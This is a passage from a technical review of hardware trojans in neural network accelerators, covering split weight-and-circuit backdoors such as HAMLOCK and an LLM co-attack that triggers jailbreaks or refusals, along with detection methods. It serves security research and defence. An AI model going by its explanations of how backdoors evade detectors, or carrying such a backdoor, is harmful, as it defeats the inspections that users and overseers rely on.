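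To set off the trojan in the gesture network, the researchers computed a 15-millisecond input that made the chosen neuron produce the trigger pattern. Computing it took about two minutes. None of the 1,341 recordings in the gesture dataset produced the pattern by accident.

One trojan was built into an accelerator on a ZCU104 board that identifies the suit of a playing card. Once triggered, it made the network classify every card as hearts, and accuracy fell from 85% to 25%. The attack relies on unusually broad access, because the same company designs the chip, trains the customer's model and supplies the compiler. That company can therefore wait until after training to choose which neuron to target.

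Work on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, is more recent. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which trojans in transformer accelerators severely reduced accuracy with very little extra hardware. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* describes an attack intended to produce a response that the attacker chooses, but it also requires edited weights.

### Comparing the overheads

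The table lists each trojan's overhead with the host's size and, where the study provides it, the number of elements added.

| Trojan | Host circuit | Host size | Largest addition | Overhead |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhao and colleagues | Memory controller | 0.904 mm² | 0.0008 mm² | 0.088% |
| Warnecke and colleagues | DPU | 37,379 lookup tables and 90,309 flip-flops | Varies with the number of weights | 0.24% |
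| Ahmed and colleagues | MNIST accelerator | 13,743 lookup tables | 922 | 6.71% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | CIFAR-10 accelerator | 25,465 lookup tables | 635 | 2.50% |
| Grimsholm and colleagues | LeNet-5 accelerator | About 45,000 lookup tables, judging by the percentage | 136 | 0.30% |
| *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* | Card classifier | 44,704 lookup tables | 62 | 0.14% |

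The trojan that adds the highest percentage of lookup tables also has the smallest host. Its 922 lookup tables would increase the DPU's total by about 2.5%, while the spiking trojan's 62 would equal 0.45% of the MNIST accelerator's total.

The host's size explains only part of the difference, because Ahmed and colleagues' trojan is also larger in absolute terms. It needs extra storage to collect all ten class scores before changing any of them, whereas the spiking trojan checks the output of one neuron. The same trojan also adds a different number of elements to different circuits. Raising the class 3 score in periodic mode took 892 extra lookup tables in the MNIST circuit and 211 in the CIFAR-10 circuit.

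Design software contributes to this variation because it rearranges the whole circuit whenever something is added. The spiking accelerator had eight fewer flip-flops with the trojan than without it, so an inspector checking for more flip-flops than expected would not have detected the tampering.

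## The same model on trusted and tampered hardware

An attacker who controls both the model and the chip can split a backdoor between them, so that it works only when the altered weights run on the altered circuit. Given a picture x and the altered weights W′, a trusted chip computes F(x, W′) and a tampered one computes G(x, W′). Since both runs use the same picture and weights, any difference in the answers comes from the circuit.

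Möller and colleagues showed that weights alone can also make untampered GPUs produce different outputs for the same picture, but their method targets one chosen picture at a time. If two chips produce different outputs for every picture that contains the same small square, rounding is an unlikely cause.

### Hu-Fu: a hidden network inside the visible one

Li, Yu and colleagues (2018) described an early attack of this kind in *Hu-Fu*. They argued that tampering with only the weights or only the circuit limits what an attacker can do. A backdoor in the weights usually needs a special pattern in the picture, such as clown glasses on a visitor's face, and a guard might stop someone wearing them. A malicious circuit does not need the pattern, but it can only make cruder changes, such as swapping the scores of two classes, and cannot make a network recognise a stranger as a particular employee.

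In this scenario, the attacker supplies both the accelerator and the software that prepares the model for it. Part of the network, called the subnet, learns the malicious behaviour. The remaining weights then learn to compensate, so the whole network gives the right answers. When the trigger is on, the circuit replaces the contributions of these remaining weights with zeros, leaving only those of the subnet. Suppose a neuron receives 5 from its subnet weights and −7 from the others. Normally the sum is −2, which ReLU turns into 0. With the trigger on, the neuron outputs 5.

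The researchers tested two subnets, each suited to a different way of arranging the arithmetic on a chip. One uses five of the nine weights in each 3-by-3 filter, and the other uses two of every eight input channels, which are the separate grids of numbers that a layer receives. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 and for a collection of 1,283 people's faces.

| Attack | Subnet | Original accuracy | Accuracy, trigger off | Attack success, trigger off | Attack success, trigger on |
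|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Swap aeroplanes and cars | 5 of 9 weights | 91.79% | 91.78% | Not listed | 92.6% |
| Swap aeroplanes and cars | 2 of 8 channels | 91.79% | 91.61% | Not listed | 70.4% |
| Swap two people | 5 of 9 weights | 99.40% | 99.51% | Not listed | 100% |
| Swap two people | 2 of 8 channels | 99.40% | 99.38% | Not listed | 100% |
| Recognise a stranger as someone else | 5 of 9 weights | 99.40% | 99.37% | 12.2% | 78.9% |
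| Recognise a stranger as someone else | 2 of 8 channels | 99.40% | 99.48% | 44.4% | 70.0% |

The swaps are the less interesting results, because a circuit can exchange two scores on its own. Only the test with the stranger needs both the circuit and the weights. For this test, Li and colleagues removed one man from the ordinary training data and trained the subnet on ten pictures of him labeled with another man's name.

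With the subnet of five weights, the circuit raised the success rate from 12.2% to 78.9%. With the subnet of two channels, it raised the rate from 44.4% to 70%, but a rate of 44.4% with the trigger off means the stranger could probably get past the camera anyway by trying a few times. The percentages match 11, 71, 40 and 63 pictures out of 90, presumably the man's remaining pictures in the collection. These pictures are video frames, so they may closely resemble the ten used in training, and the attack might do worse on a new recording.

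Li and colleagues ran the accuracy tests in TensorFlow, a machine learning library, so software imitated the tampered chip. They estimated the circuit's overhead in what they call a "simple simulation" and found almost none, because the arithmetic units on an FPGA already have a reset signal that the trojan can use. The simplest trigger is a wire connected to one of the chip's pins. *HAMLOCK* objects that using this trigger would require physical access to the device, although *Hu-Fu* also mentions triggers based on voltage, sensors or a sequence of signals.

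### HAMLOCK: recognition in the weights, the wrong answer in the circuit

*HAMLOCK*, which first appeared in October 2025 and then at USENIX Security in August 2026, divides the attack differently. The weights detect the trigger, a 3-by-3-pixel square in a corner of the image, and the circuit produces the wrong answer.

The attacker edits one neuron in the first layer, or three neurons in different layers, that have little influence on the prediction. On a tampered chip, a small circuit monitors these neurons, and when all of them signal the trigger, another circuit raises the target class's logit above the rest.

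The monitoring circuit can be small because it does not need the exact activations. A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit, eight exponent bits that give the power of two, and 23 bits for the remaining digits. For example, 20 is 1.25 × 2⁴ and 3 is 1.5 × 2¹, so the exponents alone can distinguish a large activation from a small one. The circuit in *HAMLOCK* reads only the sign bit in the simplest version and 24 exponent bits in the version with three neurons. A circuit that recognised a whole picture from its activations, as Clements and Lao proposed, might have to compare tens of thousands of bits.

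The tested models used this 32-bit format. Many accelerators for small devices use 8-bit integers instead, so the trojan would have to read different bits. Quantisation would also round the edited weights, and the published success rates do not measure the effect of that rounding.

#### Results on both kinds of hardware

The researchers tested the attack on four image datasets, including ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs. The table lists the largest accuracy loss among the versions of the attack, in percentage points.

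| Images | Network | Success on trusted hardware | Success on tampered hardware, one neuron | Success on tampered hardware, three neurons | Largest loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Traffic signs | VGG-16 | 0.0% | 100% | 96.8% | 1.0 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 0.2% | 100% | 97.0% | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.5% | 100% | 93.6% | 1.8 |
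| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 100% | 96.0% | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.1% | 100% | 93.0% | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.1% | 100% | 97.0% | 2.6 |

Ordinary classification errors could explain the 0.6% attack success rate on trusted hardware. If a CIFAR-10 classifier is wrong about 8% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will choose any particular wrong class about 0.9% of the time. The circuit therefore accounts for nearly all of the attack's success.

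The weights cause the loss of clean accuracy, which is the same on trusted and tampered hardware in every test. The paper's text gives the largest loss as 2.6 points, but its results table shows a fall of 2.8 points, from 71.6% to 68.8%, for VGG-16 on ImageNet. A customer who trained the model and kept a copy could measure a difference this large with a few thousand pictures. But the customer might blame the conversion to hardware, since quantisation alone lowered the accuracy of Warnecke and colleagues' traffic-sign classifier by 2.94 points.

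The attacker needs some ordinary pictures to prepare the version with three neurons. The researchers used 100, but five were enough for a 70% success rate in a test with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. A hardware maker would normally receive some pictures anyway to check that the finished device works.

Because the circuit makes the final decision, it can combine several signals. In one test, each of two squares in different corners activated its own neuron. When the circuit required both signals, the attack failed with either square alone and succeeded every time with both. When it required either signal, one square was enough. *HAMLOCK* also proposes triggers that depend on the order of several inputs or on the number of pictures processed, but lists no success rates for them.

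The researchers tested the original model on trusted hardware and the edited model on both kinds, but they list no results for the original model on tampered hardware, which would be a useful comparison. That situation would occur if the owner installed a clean update. The trojan might do nothing, or it might activate on ordinary pictures because nobody would have adjusted the monitored neurons to stay inactive.

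#### What the backdoor detectors found

The researchers compared their attack with DFBA, a backdoor that exists only in the weights. They first tried Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two tools that examine a whole model, and neither tool flagged any model with either backdoor.

They then tested four tools designed to pick out individual pictures containing a trigger. IBD-PSC and TED are white-box detectors, which need access to the inside of the model. STRIP and BBCAL are black-box detectors, which use only inputs and outputs. The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

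| Detector | Access | AUC for the weights-only backdoor | AUC for the split backdoor | Hardware in the split test |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| IBD-PSC | White-box | 0.98–1.00 | 0.47–0.50 | Trusted |
| TED | White-box | 0.89–0.99 | 0.47–0.51 | Trusted |
| STRIP | Black-box | 0.48–0.63 | 0.45–0.52 | Tampered |
| BBCAL | Black-box | 0.40–0.50 | 0.37–0.60 | Tampered |

The white-box results are good evidence that inspecting a model before it goes onto a chip is not enough. IBD-PSC detected every picture with the weights-only trigger and wrongly flagged at most about 10% of clean pictures. For the split backdoor, it detected at most 26.6% of triggered pictures, and in that same test it also flagged 27.5% of clean ones. The paper's text gives the highest detection rate as 12.4%, which does not match its table.

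This result follows largely from the design of the test, because the edited model gives no wrong answers on trusted hardware. The researchers did not run the white-box detectors on the model and the tampered circuit together, because they consider it impractical to access the weights inside a finished device.

STRIP and BBCAL were tested on the complete attack, including its wrong answers, and missed it. But they also missed the weights-only backdoor, so their failure is weak evidence that splitting a backdoor makes it harder to detect. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that the same tools catch an ordinary backdoor almost every time, but only IBD-PSC and TED did. No test in the paper combined tampered hardware with a detector that had caught the weights-only backdoor.

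Retraining did not remove the attack either. The one-neuron version still succeeded 100% of the time after several kinds of fine-tuning and after pruning, which deletes neurons that seem unimportant. The three-neuron version never fell below 89.5%. In one experiment, the defender had examples of the trigger, but the researchers explain that the edited model already classifies those pictures correctly, so fine-tuning has no mistake to correct. They say the attack evades defences without adjustment, but they adjusted the one-neuron version before the pruning test.

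#### The size of the circuit

The researchers synthesised the trojan and three host accelerators for a 45-nanometre process. The trojan occupies 71 square micrometres with one neuron and 100 with three, regardless of the host.

| Host accelerator | Host area | Host power | Largest area overhead | Largest power overhead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-16 | 0.095 mm² | 0.70 mW | 0.10% | 3.39% |
| LeNet | 0.158 mm² | 51.60 mW | 0.06% | 0.05% |
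| ResNet-18 | 2.840 mm² | 186.70 mW | Below 0.01% | 0.01% |

The 3.39% is relatively high because the VGG-16 accelerator uses so little power. That accelerator is also smaller than the one for LeNet, a far smaller network, because VGG-16's layers share hardware heavily. Sharing makes it harder for a trojan to locate the chosen neuron. Three neurons in different layers also produce their activations at different times, but the paper's simplified circuit compares them all at once. A trojan in a finished chip may therefore need more logic than these figures suggest.

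*HAMLOCK* calls the trojan undetectable, but the researchers did not test any hardware inspection methods. They argue that ordinary manufacturing variation would hide the extra power and that testers would never find the trigger by trying inputs. The argument about power is plausible for an overhead of 0.01% but less certain for 3.39%. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, was more optimistic about defence. He told Help Net Security that an effective defence could combine checks of the manufactured silicon with monitoring of the model's internal behaviour during use.

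The paper also does not describe building a chip or running the design on an FPGA, so the success rates probably come from a software simulation of the circuit. The rates show what would happen if the trojan worked as designed on a specialised chip, not on a commercial GPU.

### Extending the attack to language models

Raising one logit is enough to change an image classifier's answer, but a language model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A trojan that always raised the same logit would force the same token into every reply instead of producing a sensible answer. The trigger can also appear anywhere in a text, and the words around it change the activations.

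Bhunia told Help Net Security that he expected the monitoring of activations to carry over to language models. In November 2026, he, three of his four *HAMLOCK* co-authors and a new colleague published *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, which shows that it carries over only with changes. Simply making one neuron respond strongly to the trigger could raise the share of triggers recognised from 79% to 98%, but it also raised the AUC of WeightWatch, a detector that looks for the effects of changed weights, from 0.60 to 0.97.

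The new trojan instead checks which activation is larger in each of a few pairs. If every pair is in the right order, the circuit briefly writes a few unusual values into a later part of the calculation. The edited weights make the model respond to this combination with the attacker's chosen behaviour, without further help from the circuit. Ordinary text almost never produces the combination, so the model answers normally on hardware without the circuit.

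Editing the weights greatly reduces how many numbers the circuit has to store. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to make Llama-2-7B refuse requests by changing its activations but not its weights. The best version produced refusals for 82% of triggered prompts with 2,048 stored numbers, and for 27% with 100. With edited weights, 20 stored numbers were enough for 100%.

#### Three models and three kinds of attack

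The main tests used GPT-2-XL, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-2-7B, which have 1.5 to 6.7 billion parameters. The attacker wanted the model to express dislike of a topic, refuse harmless requests, or comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse (a jailbreak). The last column lists the results of BadEdit, a backdoor that exists only in the weights.

| Attack | Model | Split backdoor, trusted hardware | Split backdoor, tampered hardware | BadEdit |
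|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Negative opinion | GPT-2-XL | 3.4% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Negative opinion | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5% | 96.7% | 81.8% |
| Negative opinion | Llama-2-7B | 1.2% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| Refusal | Qwen2.5-3B | 3.3% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| Refusal | Llama-2-7B | 9.4% | 99.7% | 94.8% |
| Jailbreak | Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1% | 82.4% | 66.9% |
| Jailbreak | Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 82.0% | 64.8% |

The abstract reports a top success rate of 99.5% for triggers in the prompt, although the results table lists 99.92%. BadEdit often came close to these rates and beat the split attack in one test. Adding a circuit therefore mainly helps conceal the attack on trusted hardware, where BadEdit works as well as it does elsewhere and an inspector could find it.

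The researchers also tested two larger models. On Llama-2-70B, success rates on tampered hardware ranged from 78.2% to 96.0%. For DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the text gives a range of 89.3% to 93.0%, but that range excludes the jailbreak, which the table lists at 69.2%.

The trojan sometimes activated without a trigger. On ordinary prompts, tampered hardware raised Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate from 1.7% to 5.1% and DeepSeek-MoE-16B's from 2.1% to 9.2%. Refusing seven more harmless requests in every hundred would annoy users and might lead someone to investigate. The researchers conclude that the model's usefulness hardly changes, because its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, moved by less than one point. But the test only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so it could miss refusals that appear when the model writes a full reply.

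#### Triggers that the model writes itself

A language model's reply is fed back into it as it is generated, so the trigger can be a word in the reply instead of the prompt. If someone asks the model to recommend an AI assistant and it mentions OpenAI, the trojan can detect that name and change the rest of the answer. A filter that searches prompts for triggers would find nothing. An accelerator has a control signal that distinguishes processing the prompt from generating the reply, and the trojan uses it to ignore the same word in the prompt.

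In the refusal test, the only one that used such triggers, the attack's success rate for Llama-2-7B was 99.9% on tampered hardware and 0.0% on trusted hardware. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rates were 99.7% and 6.4%. In a separate comparison with OpenAI as the trigger, the rate for Llama-2-7B was much lower, at 76%. Concept-ROT, a weights-only backdoor, reached 78% on the same prompts, but it also activated on 70% of prompts about closely related subjects, while the split attack activated on none.

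*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* says that a backdoor in the weights cannot distinguish the two phases if the text and its context are the same. In chat models, however, the context usually differs because special markers separate the user's message from the reply, and the weights could in principle be trained to use those markers.

#### Detectors for language models

WeightWatch detected every triggered prompt for BadEdit, in all seven combinations of model and attack. For the split backdoor on trusted hardware, it detected between 2.5% and 13.5% of them, about the same as its false alarm rate. This matches the results for image classifiers.

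Another white-box detector, LCF, was set to a false-alarm rate of 10% on clean prompts. In four of the seven tests of the split backdoor, it flagged between 77% and 99% of clean prompts. It could not distinguish prompts with the trigger from those without it, but an owner expecting a 10% rate would notice that something was wrong with either the model or the detector.

Three tools that search the whole model for a backdoor, including BAIT, found nothing. The researchers list no results for these tools on BadEdit, so it is unclear whether the tools would have caught an ordinary backdoor in the same models.

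Unlike the white-box tools, some detectors were also tested against the complete attack on tampered hardware, and a few picked up a signal. ConfGuard, which monitors the model's output, had an AUC of 0.84 in the refusal test with Qwen2.5-3B. It flagged only 11% of triggered prompts at its chosen threshold, but a different threshold might have caught more. In the jailbreak test with Llama-2-7B, its AUC was 0.21, so it usually scored clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. These scores still distinguished the two kinds of prompt, but a defender would have to know in advance to reverse them.

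BEAT, a black-box detector made for jailbreaks, did much better. It examines the start of the reply and caught 93% of triggered prompts for Llama-2-7B and 97% for Qwen2.5-3B, with false alarms on 5% of clean prompts. When the harmful part came later in the reply, it caught only 5% to 12%. The split therefore hides the backdoor from someone who inspects only the model, but does not by itself hide the behaviour of the finished device.

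#### Four lookup tables

The researchers added the trojan to an open-source FPGA design that runs a small language model. They report that the trojan required four more lookup tables and six more flip-flops, and raised the estimated power from 10.294 to 10.301 watts. The design's name indicates that the model has 260,000 parameters, which would make Llama-2-7B about 26,000 times as large.

The four extra lookup tables are the difference between two complete builds, not the size of the trojan. Comparing two 32-bit activations involves 64 bits, and a lookup table on this FPGA takes at most six inputs, so a single comparison should need at least eleven tables. The design software must have saved space elsewhere, as it did in the spiking accelerator. The same results show the share of the FPGA's lookup tables in use rising from 25.78% to 25.82%, which would be an increase of roughly 360 tables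 rather than four.

*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* does not explicitly state how the researchers measured the attack's success, but the evidence suggests they used software that imitated the circuit. Their FPGA design is far too small for the models they attacked, and they write that their circuit simulations confirm "hardware functionality rather than semantic attack success". The simulations show that the right values change at the right moment, but not that a language model gives the attacker's answer. The success rates and the overhead therefore come from different systems, and no experiment combined a large language model with the tampered circuit. The researchers excluded physical tests, such as measuring a real chip's power use, from their study.

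## Tests of ways to detect the trojans

An inspector may have only the finished chip, or may also have its design files, measurements of its power use, or a clean reference to compare it with. Detectors that inspect only the model use none of these, so they cannot find a malicious circuit. Methods that do use them can, but each fails against certain attackers.

### Testing the finished chip

The simplest test is to run inputs through the chip and compare its answers with the correct ones. Suppose the chip gives wrong answers for a fraction p of random inputs. The chance that it answers N random inputs correctly is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 5% when p is 3/N. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 inputs can say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A chip that processes 30 images a second could still give a wrong answer about every two minutes at that rate.

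Most trojans fire by accident far less often than that. A trigger that has to match 32 random bits fires about once in 4.3 billion inputs, so 10,000 tests have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of setting it off. For a 95% chance, the tester would need almost 13 billion inputs, which would take more than 13 years at 30 a second. A simulator or test rig that ran a million inputs a second would need less than four hours, but the attacker can double the trigger's length to 64 bits, and the same rig would then need about 1.75 million years.

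The bound also applies only to the kind of input the tester uses. A trojan that responds to a particular sticker can cause a failure rate of zero on ordinary photographs and 100% on photographs of the sticker, so testing more ordinary photographs will not reveal it. If the trigger is a counter, detection depends on how long the chip runs without a reset, which is why FINN's single-input check missed a trojan of this kind.

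Factory tests also do not look for extra gates, because engineers generate the tests from the netlist to check that every intended gate works. Dorschel and colleagues recommend functional and electrical tests as a routine step because they are cheap, but not as a substitute for physical inspection. Any attacker who can choose a rare trigger can defeat these tests, whether they work for the designer, the IP vendor or the foundry, so the tests mainly catch crude sabotage.

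### Measuring power use

Gates draw current when they switch, so a trojan can affect a chip's power use even while its payload is inactive. Its trigger has to keep monitoring the data, and a counter changes with every image. An inspector can record a power trace, which is the chip's power use over time, and compare it with traces from a clean chip.

A trojan's effect on power use may be tiny. The trojan in *HAMLOCK* added only 0.01% to the estimated power use of a ResNet-18 accelerator. If random noise made each measurement vary by 1%, an inspector could average 160,000 power traces to reduce the noise to 0.0025%. But averaging does not remove the manufacturing variation between chips, which can hide an extra 0.01%. Detectors therefore usually look for changes in the shape of the trace instead of its overall level.

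In *Unsupervised Detection of Ring-Oscillator Hardware Trojans via Autoencoder Power Analysis*, Sarker and Dofe used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. They trained it only on power traces from a clean circuit, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar traces badly. Their data consisted of 20,000 traces from a clean circuit and 20,000 from a circuit with a trojan. The reconstruction errors were significantly higher for the trojan traces. An inspector using this method needs a clean circuit but no examples of trojans.

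The trojan was in an encryption circuit on an FPGA, not a neural accelerator. It was a ring oscillator, a loop of gates that switches continuously while active. A ring oscillator uses much more power than a few comparators checking for a trigger, so the experiment does not show that the method would find a typical trojan in an accelerator before it acts.

*A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (2023) presents UniGuard, a tool for neural accelerators that monitors power use on an FPGA while the network runs. It detected attacks with 94.0% accuracy, but it was designed to detect attacks on AI models in general, not hardware trojans specifically. The accuracy figure also doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. If 6% of ordinary runs caused a false alarm, a device that processes 30 images a second would raise almost two false alarms every second.

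A 2026 journal paper by Baltagi and colleagues is more directly relevant because it covers the use of power traces to detect trojans in AI accelerators. Bhunia, Kule and Rahaman (2026) cite it in *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* but do not include it in their comparison of detection rates.

Laser imaging can reveal a trojan without triggering it. In one study, researchers varied the supply voltage of FPGAs, which made inactive circuitry visible to a laser. In three case studies on 28- and 20-nanometre FPGAs, they detected small changes in the logic and wiring without damaging the device. The study's abstract appears in the US National Science Foundation's record for a different paper, *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, which is about power traces.

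If a designer or IP vendor puts the trojan into every chip, inspectors have no clean chip to compare against. They can compare against a simulation of the design instead, but this works only if the design itself is clean.

### Proving properties of the design

An inspector with the RTL can use formal verification, in which software tries to prove that a circuit has a given property for all inputs. If the property does not hold, the software produces a counterexample. Because the software considers every input, a rare trigger does not hide a trojan as it would in an ordinary test.

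Chen, Huang and colleagues tried this on a small digit classifier in *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*. The network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers and classifies MNIST digits with 99.64% accuracy. They wrote five trojans, each of which activates a set number of clock cycles after a particular sequence of inputs and then acts on every later input. Four feed wrong pixels or weights into the calculation, and the fifth copies the weights to the chip's output. On average, the trojans increased the circuit's area by 0.4% and its power use by 0.33%, and added no delay.

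The researchers simulated the circuit with randomly chosen images for seven days without triggering a trojan. They then switched the trojans on deliberately and tested each one with 5,000 images.

| What the trojan does | Accuracy when active |
|---|---:|
| No trojan | 99.64% |
| Replaces one pixel | 96.96% |
| Replaces five pixels | 45.42% |
| Replaces all nine pixels | 11.40% |
| Replaces the weights | 6.32% |
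| Leaks the weights | 99.64% |

An accuracy test would not detect the leak, even while it was happening. But all five trojans create a route through the circuit that should not exist, and the researchers wrote two properties to rule out such routes: all data entering the calculation must come through the on-chip memory, and nothing stored in that memory may reach the chip's output without passing through the convolution unit. JasperGold, a commercial tool, found a forbidden route for every trojan, in 0.3 seconds on average, and displayed it.

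This is the clearest success against trojans in a neural accelerator, but the same researchers wrote both the trojans and the properties. A trojan can do damage without creating a forbidden route. For example, the trojan that Ahmed and colleagues inserted through FINN adds a number to a class score that the network has already calculated correctly. Detecting it would require a property that defines the correct score. Chen, Huang and colleagues also wrote properties for each module's operations, but the detections they illustrate come from the two rules about routes.

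They did not test a larger design, so the 0.3-second result is weak evidence of how the method scales. Each additional bit of storage can double the number of states a circuit can be in, and the DPU has more than 90,000 flip-flops. Verification tools avoid examining these states one at a time, but they can still run out of time or memory. Rules about where data can travel are more promising for a big accelerator because checking them is usually easier than proving that a large calculation is correct.

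Someone also has to write the properties to check, and more computing time can't make up for a missing property. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys ways to use AI, including language models, in this kind of work, motivated mainly by AI accelerators.

A formal verification rule about data routes might have caught Warnecke and colleagues' trojan, because its malicious weights come from hidden storage instead of the external memory. But the inspector would have needed readable code, which Xilinx does not provide. An IP vendor can therefore defeat formal verification by withholding the code. A foundry or a malicious synthesis tool can also defeat it by adding the trojan after the RTL passes inspection.

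### Detectors trained on other circuits

An inspector can train a neural network to recognise trojans from examples instead of writing rules to find them. Many recent detectors represent the circuit as a graph, with points for signals or gates and lines for the connections between them. This kind of detector, called a graph neural network, repeatedly combines information about each point with information about its neighbours to learn what suspicious groups of points look like.

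In *TROJAN-GUARD*, Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on RTL code. Their best version detected 92.30% of the designs with trojans, and 98.66% of the designs it flagged contained a trojan. The dataset had only 51 designs, 40 of them with trojans. The named examples are processors, encryption circuits and a communication circuit, and none is a neural accelerator.

The false-alarm rate is very uncertain because there were so few clean designs. Each test set contained about two, so one false alarm would have meant a rate of about 50% in that run. Even if the detector had cleared all 11 clean designs in the collection, the true rate could be as high as 24% (at 95% confidence).

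The figure of 98.66% also depends on most of the designs being infected. Suppose only one design in 1,000 contains a trojan and the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean designs. Out of 100,000 designs, it would correctly flag about 92 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

Bhunia, Kule and Rahaman's detector classifies each gate in a netlist as trojan or normal. On average across 21 circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with known trojans, it detected 99.59% of trojan gates and correctly classified 99.98% of normal ones. According to the counts in their results table, it missed 2 of 1,479 trojan gates and raised two or three false alarms among about 75,000 normal gates. The rates listed for three circuits contradict these counts, but they are probably misprints because the overall averages match the counts.

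These results are impressive, but the circuits are small and none is a neural accelerator. Some of the trojans are also large. In one circuit, the trojan makes up 731 of about 7,200 gates, or 10%, a far larger share than Warnecke and colleagues' trojan does in the DPU. At a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, an accelerator with ten million gates would produce 2,000 false alarms. An inspector could check that many but would have to recognise the real trojan among them.

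Accelerators may also be harder to check for trojans than these circuits, though only a test on accelerators would settle this. A pooling unit, which picks the largest of several activations, consists of comparators and multiplexers. A simple trojan needs the same parts to detect its trigger and replace a value. A detector trained on processors could flag every pooling unit, or learn to ignore such groups of parts and miss the trojan.

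#### A backdoor in the detector

A learned detector is itself a neural network, so it can contain a weight backdoor, as Pan and Mishra demonstrated in *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*. In their scenario, a company outsources the training of its detector or downloads a trained one. The supplier adds a hidden part that reverses the detector's classification when a circuit contains a certain harmless-looking arrangement of gates.

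Pan and Mishra used 50 netlists from Trust-Hub, again with no mention of neural accelerators. The clean detector was 98.5% accurate. The backdoored versions were slightly less accurate overall, but their attack success rate reached 100%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor. One attacker must control both the detector and the circuit, or two attackers must cooperate. An inspector can make the attack harder by training the detector in-house or by using several detectors from unrelated suppliers.

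Even a trustworthy learned detector can miss a trojan unlike those in its training data. It also cannot detect changes that the foundry makes after the inspector has examined the design.

### Comparing the chip with its layout

An inspector can check whether a foundry has changed the design by photographing the circuit and comparing the pictures with the layout. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this on four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose its standard cells (small ready-made blocks, such as single logic gates), then photographed the cells with an electron microscope.

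The researchers could not tamper with existing chips, so one team changed the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The other team had to find the differences without knowing where they were. In each design, four of the differences looked like cells a foundry had added and six like cells it had replaced. In total, 40 of 3.4 million cells differed.

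| Chip | Cells | Imaging time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The 517 false alarms, about 0.015% of all cells, were few enough for a person to check by hand. Dust or debris affected 161 cells.

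The chips came from Moos's doctoral research, and the published accounts do not describe them as neural accelerators. This matters less than it would for a learned detector, because the software compares cells one by one, whatever the circuit is for. But the changes were at random positions and did not form working trojans. A real trojan usually consists of many cells, and the inspector needs to find only one of them. If each cell had a 50% chance of escaping notice, independently of the others, a ten-cell trojan would go undetected about once in 1,000 times.

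#### Cells that look the same

An attacker who knows how the inspection works would choose cells that look alike but have different functions, so Dorschel and colleagues looked for such cells. They compared the positions of vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the pictures. To reduce noise, they combined 50 pictures of each type of cell and calculated the share of vias that matched between two types.

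Their method found all 40 of the original changes. It also produced fewer false alarms than the earlier method on three of the four chips, but more on the 65-nanometre one. It could not distinguish certain pairs of cells, because their vias were in identical positions. The 28-nanometre library contained five such pairs, and the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries contained one each. Most of these pairs are logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it.

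To show that this matters, the researchers altered the layout of a small processor, swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version and three in a 65-nanometre version. The changes disabled the check that stops ordinary programs from using privileged functions. The researchers did not manufacture the altered processor. The trojan had no trigger, so it would always be active. In an accelerator, a permanent inversion would often spoil ordinary results and show up in testing. A trojan with a trigger would need many more swaps, with a suitable lookalike available for each.

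A designer can largely avoid this problem by not using the lookalike cells. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28-nanometre processor increased its area by 0.013%, its delay by 0.047% and its power use by 0.022%. The foundry could still insert an excluded cell, but the swap would be visible because the design would no longer contain a cell that looked the same.

#### From research chips to large accelerators

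Imaging is much harder for a large modern accelerator. Photographing just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took about 36 hours. The hard-wired language model proposed by Liu, Chen and colleagues would cover about 827 square millimetres on each of its 16 chips. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years per chip. Ruhr University Bochum notes that some microscopes are designed specifically for photographing chips, but leading accelerators also have features much smaller than 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink.

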